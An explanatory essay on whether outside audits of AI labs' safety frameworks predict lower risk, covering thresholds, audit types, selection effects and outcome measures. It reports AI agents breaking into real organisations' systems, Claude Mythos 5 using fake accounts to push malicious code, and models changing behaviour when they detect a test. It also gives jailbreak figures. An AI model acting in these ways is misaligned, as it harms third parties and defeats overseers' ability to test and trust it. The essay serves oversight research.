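# Do Audited Safety Commitments at AI Labs Predict Lower Risk?

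## What safety commitments and audits are, and what it means to predict lower risk

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for, what results trigger action, and what safeguards follow. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller developers have frameworks. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely given what a model can do, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse, or guarding the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in advanced ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),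 a research synthesis produced with help from more than 100 experts.

Companies wrote these policies themselves and, at first, also judged their own compliance. Outsiders now do some of the checking. An audit, in the broad sense, is any structured check by people outside the team responsible. Whether a passed audit means that dangerous capability or misuse has become less of a threat depends heavily on what the auditor examined.

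### How a framework works

The central device is the if-then commitment, in which a company commits to a certain action if a model has a certain capability. The company starts from a threat, such as an amateur making a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that threat markedly worse, and tests new models against it. A model over the threshold needs safeguards, and someone senior decides whether to release it with those safeguards in place. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides testing into two rounds. Developers first test the model's capabilities. If the model is over the threshold, they then test the safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

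Marlow, an invented company, has a framework that covers one threat: a person without specialist training making a dangerous virus. To test a new model, Marlow runs what researchers call an uplift trial. It gives 40 biology graduates a harmless stand-in task that calls for similar skills. Half of them work with the model and half with only an internet search. Eleven of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it. Marlow had set the threshold in advance at more than a doubling of the success rate, so the model has crossed it. Under the framework, Marlow must now install a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests, monitor accounts for repeated attempts, and tighten control over the weights. A team of hired attackers spends two weeks trying to get past the filter and finds one way through, which the engineers close. A committee reads the results and the chief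 executive approves the release.

Real thresholds are wordier and harder to test. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. For such models, the company promises safeguards including filters, access controls and paid hunts for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make the safeguards fail. Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep the decision inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final determination. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject the recommendation.

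Tests do not always give a result as clean as Marlow's. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon, according to a November update to that year's *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The companies deserve credit for acting on this doubt, but the doubt also means that whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a matter of judgement.

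Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, turned some of its own obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, and added regular Risk Reports in which it assesses the overall danger from its models. Parts of these voluntary policies were also becoming law, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices correspond to the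 requirements in California and the European Union.

### Four jobs that people call an audit

Model evaluation, in which outsiders test the model itself, is the oldest of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in areas including long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. The testers may rerun the company's own tests to check its results, or use their own methods and attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Either way, the findings cover one model at one point in time.

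In a compliance review, the auditor asks whether the company did what its framework says. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the auditor asks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass a compliance review. Anthropic commissions a compliance review roughly once a year, and under its policy the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The least thorough version that Homewood and colleagues describe relies on material such as public statements and organisation charts, while in the most thorough one the reviewers also interview staff and examine monitoring systems and code.

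In a risk report, a company sets out its argument about how dangerous its models are, and an outside reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026) did this in May 2026 for the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that deals with AI automating research and development. Anthropic asks such reviewers whether the report contains enough information to judge the risk, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and what would reduce the risk further. Its policy requires a full review only when the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, can also ask for a review.

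The newest arrangement is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company for a period with agreed access. In October 2026, after signing a White House accord on outside evaluation, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described pilots by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilots have specific, limited tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week check on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards.

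Assessors with close access to a lab may still be unable to show the public much of what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

Because the word "audit" covers all of this, some researchers want a scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, and a pass at a higher level supports stronger conclusions. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with access to the model through its ordinary programming interface and a limited amount of private information. At the highest, they verify continuously, with a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, and look for active attempts to deceive them.

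### From a promise to less harm

A published commitment makes the world safer only if a chain of four links holds:

commitment → compliance → working safeguard → less harm

Marlow shows how each link can break. Its commitment covers viruses, so if the model is also good at helping people make toxins, Marlow can keep every promise without reducing that danger. Compliance fails if Marlow is running late for a launch and skips the two weeks of attacks on the filter. Marlow could also do everything on the list and still have a filter that does not work. That last failure is common enough to take seriously. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that uses specially built inputs to get round a model's safeguards. The figures covered major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, all of which had safeguards of some kind. Attackers with ten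 attempts succeeded about half the time.

Less harm is the hardest link to secure because no single company controls it. A safeguard can greatly lower the risk from one company's model while lowering the risk to the public only a little. Even if Marlow's filter is excellent, a determined amateur can try a competitor's model or download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy and alter. Such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Anthropic defends its 2026 rewrite on the same grounds, arguing that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. One can accept that premise and still doubt that it justifies a weaker promise.

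An auditor can inspect any one of these links and never touch the others.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What the model can do, and sometimes whether its safeguards withstand attack | Whether the company follows its framework; what happens with models used only inside the company |
| Compliance review | Whether the company took the steps it promised | Whether those steps were the right ones, and whether they work |
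| Review of a risk report | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | Whether the evidence is complete, and whether daily practice matches the report |
| Embedded assessment | Whatever the agreed scope covers, such as training, internal tests or monitoring | Anything outside that scope |

None of the four is a count of actual harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a narrower point, that tests of the finished model can miss important risks. Some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognize that it could be under test, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can change how it behaves. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote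 this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right, at least about what a test of a finished model can miss.

A company can also break its framework without making anything more dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance with its first framework found a handful of lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. That is plausible for the delay but more doubtful for the weak testing, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look harmless. A compliance reviewer who only counted breaches would score the two lapses the same.

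### Two meanings of "predict"

Suppose that, some years from now, companies that passed their audits have had fewer serious incidents than other companies. People would say that audits predict lower risk, and they could mean one of two things.

They might mean that the audits made the companies safer. The causal effect of an audit is the change in outcomes that would not have happened without it. Homewood and colleagues give three reasons to expect some effect, at least on compliance. Research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. An independent reviewer can also notice lapses that the company overlooked, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Or they might mean only that the companies that pass were already safer. This is selection, a difference that arises because safer or riskier organisations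 are the ones that get audited or certified.

An audit can predict lower risk without causing it. In an invented example, five of ten AI companies are careful and each has a 2% chance of a serious incident per year, while the other five are careless and each has a 10% chance. The careful companies all volunteer for an audit and pass, but the audit changes nothing. The audited companies' risk is 8 percentage points lower than the others', and this gap is entirely a selection effect, because only the careful companies chose to be audited.

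Now let a regulator send auditors to the careless five instead, and suppose that the auditors force changes that cut the risk there from 10% to 7%. The audited companies now look worse than the unaudited ones, at 7% against 2%, even though the audits have prevented almost a third of the incidents that would have occurred. The arithmetic behind both cases is the same:

observed gap = causal effect on the audited companies + gap that would have existed anyway

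With volunteers, the raw difference is −8, which is an effect of 0 plus a selection difference of −8. With the regulator's choice, it is +5, which is an effect of −3 plus a selection difference of +8. A raw comparison gives only the total, which can have the opposite sign from the effect.

A regulator deciding whether to make audits compulsory needs to know the causal effect. If the audit in the first case became compulsory, the five careless companies would pay for it and remain as dangerous as before. An insurer setting a premium has an easier problem, because it only needs to know which companies are likely to have an incident. In the first case, a pass predicts this very well, whatever the reason. The same is true for a hospital or a bank choosing between suppliers.

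The insurer should still be cautious. A pass is informative there because careless companies do not have one. Once a pass brings cheaper insurance or more customers, those companies have a reason to get one the easiest way they can, perhaps by choosing a lenient auditor or a narrow scope. The insurer can then no longer use a pass to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

### The evidence at the start of 2026, and a better-studied field

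When Bengio and colleagues reviewed the subject in February 2026, there was very little evidence that AI companies' commitments predict lower risk in either sense. They judged that the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks "is uncertain", in large part because information was missing. Most frameworks were recent, companies had published little that outsiders could check, and no standardised external audits existed, so few outsiders had assessed compliance. Analysts had also questioned how clear the frameworks were and how robust their thresholds were, and companies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries. A study had found that AI companies kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others. Bengio and colleagues still called the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies have,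 and said that their practical effect depends on how well and how fully companies carry them out.

Later in 2026, METR and others took on outside reviews and embedded assessments. These begin to fill the gap in external checking but cannot yet provide a record of outcomes.

Workplace safety has such a record, which makes it the main comparison for AI audits. Government inspectors have visited factories and building sites for decades, employers count injuries, and in some studies workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, which avoids selection bias. The comparison is far from perfect because workplace injuries are common enough to count from year to year, whereas a catastrophe caused with the help of an AI model would be rare, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that a lab's safeguards work.

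## Choosing an outcome that measures risk and not safety activity

Before reading an audit, a reader should write down which number should fall if the company's commitment works. That number should come from an outcome measure, which tracks harm or how easy harm is to cause. Companies often publish measures of safety activity instead. For example, OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, that it had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. These are single methods of attack that work across many kinds of forbidden request. The hours measure OpenAI's effort and don't show how hard the model is to misuse.

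It matters that the outcome is chosen before the results are seen, because someone who chooses afterward can nearly always find a flattering one. Suppose four unrelated outcomes each have an even chance of improving in a given year through luck alone. The chance that at least one improves is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. A hostile reader has the same chance of finding one that got worse. In 2026, a sympathetic reader could have cited some models' safeguards, which held out for hours against experts, while a hostile reader could have cited the AI agents that broke into the systems of real companies.

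### Attempts, failures and harm

A rough formula helps to sort the candidates:

risk = attempts × chance that safeguards fail × harm if they do

For misuse, an attempt is a person trying to get dangerous help from a model. For a model that acts on its own, an attempt is any occasion on which it could do serious damage, so attempts rise as people use agents more. Frameworks aim mostly at the second term, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which filters, access controls and account monitoring all reduce. These measures may also deter some attackers, but others will go to a competitor's model. The third term depends largely on the model's capabilities, which companies are working hardest to increase.

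In hacking, that increase has been fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Doubling every 4.7 months means growing almost sixfold in a year. In December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network the institute had built, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

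Better safeguards and rising danger can therefore go together. Marlow, the invented company with the virus filter, might have figures like these:

| | Attempts | Chance safeguards fail | Average harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 10% | $1 million | $20 million |
| This year, with a better filter | 300 | 5% | $4 million | $60 million |
| This year, had Marlow kept the old filter | 300 | 10% | $4 million | $120 million |

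The better filter halves the expected harm compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the public still faces three times as much expected harm as last year. The fair test of Marlow's commitment is whether risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, not whether it is lower than last year. That test depends on the bottom row, which nobody can observe, so it is hard to show that a commitment changed any outcome.

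A company can follow its framework while the third term grows. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as better at scientific reasoning than earlier models. Anthropic judged that it was still below the next threshold for biological weapons and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A compliance reviewer could properly approve that decision. But if the better reasoning carries over to weapons work even slightly, the same safeguards are now applied to a more dangerous model.

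The formula leaves out how the terms affect one another. A more capable model may attract more attackers. Greater capability alone seems to do little to help a model resist them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. The effort that companies put into defences seemed to matter much more.

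### What a clean record can rule out

Catastrophes are the outcome that people care about most, and the obvious approach would be to count them. Take six companies with frameworks, watched for three years each, which makes 18 company-years, and suppose that none of them causes a catastrophe. If each company-year carries the same chance *p* of one, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the record allows at 95% confidence:

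*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15.3%

If we instead use an average rate, which allows for more than one catastrophe at a company in a year, the upper limit is 3.0 ÷ 18, or about 16.7%. This calculation uses a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the annual rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* years without an event.

So 18 clean company-years are compatible with an annual risk as high as roughly 15 to 17% per company, though the true figure could be far lower. The record barely distinguishes a 1% annual risk from a 5% one, which would be appalling. The chance of 18 clean years would be 83% at 1% and 40% at 5%. Lowering the ceiling to 1% would take about 300 clean company-years.

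Even that is too generous, because the calculation treats the years as alike and independent. The models of 2024 could do much less than those of 2026, so a quiet 2024 is weak evidence about the present. Companies also use similar safeguards, so one new attack method could defeat safeguards at several companies in the same month.

Anyone judging an audit therefore needs a substitute that happens or can be measured often enough to show a change. There are four main candidates.

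### Uplift trials

If participants in an uplift trial like Marlow's use a model with its safeguards switched off, the trial measures capability, which is relevant to the third term of the formula. The trial also measures the safeguards if participants use the version that customers get. Keeping a promise to build better filters can improve only the result for the customer version, so readers need to know which version produced the result a company quotes.

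UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has one of the clearest public figures. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery, the re-creation of a virus from scratch. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* incorrectly describes this as "almost five times more likely". Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a 54% success rate. That is 2.7 times as likely, which would still be a large effect.

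Someone with a written protocol must still get the materials and do the bench work to make a virus. The institute did test selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring, and Transformer also reports the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The report's age is a bigger weakness. It covers models released up to October 2025, so the figure of 4.7 doesn't describe any of the models on sale a year later.

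The public often has only a company's judgment for those. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Such a judgment can trigger safeguards, but it is too coarse to show whether risk rose or fell between two models that receive the same one.

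### Expert time needed to defeat safeguards

The second candidate is the time or money skilled testers need to get past a model's misuse safeguards. It comes closest to the term that frameworks try to change. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later one's. This is real progress, but a comparison of two systems does not show that every company improved. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

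The 2026 figures are mixed. UK AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The institute also defeated GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round of testing before launch, sometimes within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cited OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the reported weaknesses, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

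FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the same kind of resistance in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four models that faced the same tests in July. Getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Yet in other results from the same month, testers had repeatedly beaten GPT-5.6's safeguards. Both results can be true, because the testers differed in skill, budget and access, and OpenAI was still making changes before launch. An auditor who reports that "the safeguards withstood attack" therefore tells the reader very little unless the auditor also says who attacked, for how long and which version.

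The time an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards is also an imperfect measure of harm. UK AISI warns that a model's compliance with a dangerous request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The seven hours the first expert needed are also a poor guide to how long the protection will last, because once an attacker publishes a working method, the next person may need only minutes.

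### Misuse cases found by companies

The misuse cases that companies find on their own services are an appealing outcome to measure because they involve real people trying to do damage. Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses showing that criminals and groups linked to states use AI tools in cyber operations. For scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated content, they report that the harm is well documented but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Without such data, there is no reliable 2026 rate to compare with an earlier year.

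The count would be hard to interpret anyway, because it mixes how much misuse there is with how much of it the company catches:

cases found = cases that occurred × share detected

If 100 people misuse Marlow's model and Marlow catches 20% of them, it reports 20 cases. If the next year it installs better monitoring that catches 50%, and only 80 people misuse the model, it reports 40 cases, twice as many even though misuse fell by a fifth.

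A lab can make its count of misuse more useful by estimating how many cases it misses. UK AISI used an automated monitor to count models' attempts to cheat in its tests, checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and described its totals as lower bounds. If a lab published its miss rate alongside its misuse figures, outsiders could estimate the true total. It should also report blocked attempts separately from those that got through, since more blocked attempts could mean that the safeguards are working.

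Injury statistics have had the same problem for decades. Employers in the United States keep their own injury logs, and a low count can help them win contracts or avoid attention. In a 2009 review of these records, the US Government Accountability Office reported that more than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed had been pressured to undertreat workers to keep injuries off the log. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the logs of 38 construction contractors with medical records. Contractors with a good safety climate had left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 81% for those with a poor one.

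That second result makes companies harder to compare than uniform under-reporting would. If every contractor hid half its injuries, the safest would still have the lowest count, but when careless contractors hide more, the ranking can reverse. Similarly, a lab that barely looks for misuse may report the least misuse in the industry.

### Serious incidents involving AI agents

In 2026, several agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, caused trouble outside the tests they were meant to be taking. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). Later that month, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted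 real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

These incidents are closer to the feared harm than any laboratory score is. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that recent incidents had created.

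Yearly incident counts are unreliable, though, because they depend on how thoroughly a lab searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search had missed a set of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth case there, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The much larger search makes the total of four believable.

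All of the incidents in Anthropic's two assessments happened during tests with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. They are good evidence of how the models behave and how well the testers contained them, but provide almost no evidence about the filters ordinary customers encounter. A framework that requires more hacking tests creates more opportunities for accidents, so a rate is a fairer measure than a count. The rate could be incidents above a set severity per thousand test runs, with the same internet access rules in every run.

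### When a model recognises the test

Outcomes that rely on observing a model's behaviour can also be distorted by evaluation awareness, which is the model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A constant error would still allow comparisons between models, but evaluation awareness can increase from one model to the next. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't detect a test and in 2% when they do. The older model detects a test half the time, so testers record misbehaviour in 6% of cases. The newer one detects a test 95% of the time, so the recorded rate falls to 2.4%, even though it is just as likely as the older model to misbehave when it doesn't detect a test.

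Suspicion in real tests has reached about that level. UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure doesn't show how much suspicion distorts the results.

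Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found evidence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because no one can correct the audit score without knowing the size of the effect.

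Researchers can estimate how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by editing its written reasoning. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when the team removed passages where it recognised a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. This suggests that ordinary tests make models look better than they are, although the speaker cautioned that a model may still be aware of the test after those passages are removed.

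The opposite error is also possible. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real was therefore a poor excuse, and the researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI still disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. An outsider could not tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

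A model may even adjust to the person asking. In *user awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, invented colleagues of theirs, celebrities and ordinary people. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. The shifts were larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often.

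Smaller comparisons on 24 models from six families mostly showed shifts in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues say the effects are not obviously harmful so far, and most are too small to overturn an audit. It is more worrying that they are hard to detect. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in under 3% of their reasoning, yet their behaviour still shifted. An assessor from a famous safety organisation who logs in under their own name could therefore see slightly different behaviour from what customers see, with no sign of the difference in the written reasoning.

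### Low injury rates before major accidents

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 others. Operators had overfilled a distillation tower while its instruments gave false readings, and flammable liquid escaped and ignited. In the previous 30 years, 23 people had died at the refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that a very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of how safe the site was.

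A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker examined BP's five American refineries and concluded in 2007 that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. Process safety means keeping explosive and toxic materials inside the equipment, whereas personal safety means preventing falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which are frequent and hurt one or two people at a time. Gloves and handrails can improve a refinery's injury rate even if a level gauge is faulty.

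Five years after Texas City, on 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on this record. Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its injury figures.

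Even if the injury figures had been accurate, BP would still have been wrong, because the figures measured a different hazard. AI companies could make the same mistake by relying on an overall rate of harmful answers. Most requests that break a company's rules concern lesser harms than a biological weapon. Those requests would largely determine the average, so it could improve while the biological safeguards got worse. The level of protection can differ greatly between types of harm. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* reported that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

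The outcome should therefore concern the same hazard as the commitment. For Marlow's promise about viruses, the outcome could be the number of hours an outside team with a fixed budget needs to get usable help from the version customers have. An uplift trial on the same version could also show whether the filter takes longer to bypass but gives away much more each time it fails.

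## Reading what the commitment requires

An auditor can catch a broken promise only if it is clear what would count as breaking it. Suppose Marlow promises to "apply appropriate safeguards in a timely manner". Almost nothing in its records could prove that it had broken this promise, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a clean compliance review. It helps to read the framework before the audit to see whether its commitments are specific enough to check.

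### How vague the frameworks are

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 of the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026). The criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and others checked the scores for consistency. Definite commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

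Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic's May 2025 policy. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company with the median score could triple it to 54% by matching the best-scoring company on each criterion.

Risk analysis was the weakest area. No company specified how much risk it would accept in terms of both likelihood and severity. None scored above 10% on measurable targets for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Nine of the 12 scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. An auditor would need most of these things to determine how compliance relates to risk.

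Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or tell whether it did what it committed to. The wording tends to be vaguer where the stakes are highest, such as on when a company would pause development.

A company could score well with a capability threshold set far too high, or badly because it keeps good practices private, so the scores are not safety ratings. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. I put less weight on the ranking than on the finding about wording, which anyone can check against the frameworks.

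### What OpenAI's framework let its leaders do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined only the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. They sorted its provisions, from weakest to strongest, into actions it allows, encourages, requests or demands. In their reading, it requests tests for AI self-improvement and for help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but demands no tests.

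That headline is less damning than it sounds, because part of their reasoning is that the framework is only a PDF file, and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. Their account of who can set the rules aside is more useful. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the internal advisory group, can reject its recommendations, and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions.

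Coggins and colleagues doubt the board's independence, partly because they believed the chief executive, Sam Altman, still helped lead its safety committee. They relied on an announcement from May 2024, and Altman left the committee that September. So the board is a better check than they suggest, but it still has to choose to act. Under this version, OpenAI could have released a model against its safety group's advice and still passed a compliance review.

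### Five questions to ask of each sentence

Readers can test any sentence in a framework by asking who acts, on what trigger, by when, with what evidence, and who may waive it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026, has good examples of strong and weak wording.

The strong sentence is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Under the weak one, Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to the safeguards described in such a report "do not significantly increase the level of risk".

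| Question | Publishing Risk Reports | Changing a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Internal experts draft the report; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | Anthropic, with nobody named |
| On what trigger? | The calendar | A lasting change to a safeguard described in a report |
| By when? | Within six months of the last report | No deadline |
| With what evidence? | A public report with a list of required contents | No measure of a "strong attempt" or a "significant" increase |
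| Who may waive it? | Nobody, unless the board changes the policy | Nobody needs to, because the wording is loose enough |

The commitment makes a stronger promise about publishing reports than about danger. Anthropic could publish every report on time, and a reviewer would have to find that it had kept that promise, even if each report described a higher risk than the last. A reviewer who suspected that a change had weakened a safeguard would have little to measure the change against.

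The weak sentence could be much stronger if it committed Anthropic to steps that an auditor could check. For example, Anthropic could promise that a named manager will repeat the attack test from the last Risk Report before any lasting change to a filter. If attackers succeed more often than they did in that report, the change would need the board's approval, and Anthropic would publish the exception within 14 days.

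Anthropic has written promises almost this precise. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It gave itself until January 1, 2027, and planned to document the result in a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated attack system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific enough for an outsider to judge it. However, the goal was part of the company's roadmap, whose goals the policy describes as "not hard commitments", so Anthropic hasn't bound itself to keep some of its most checkable promises about safeguards.

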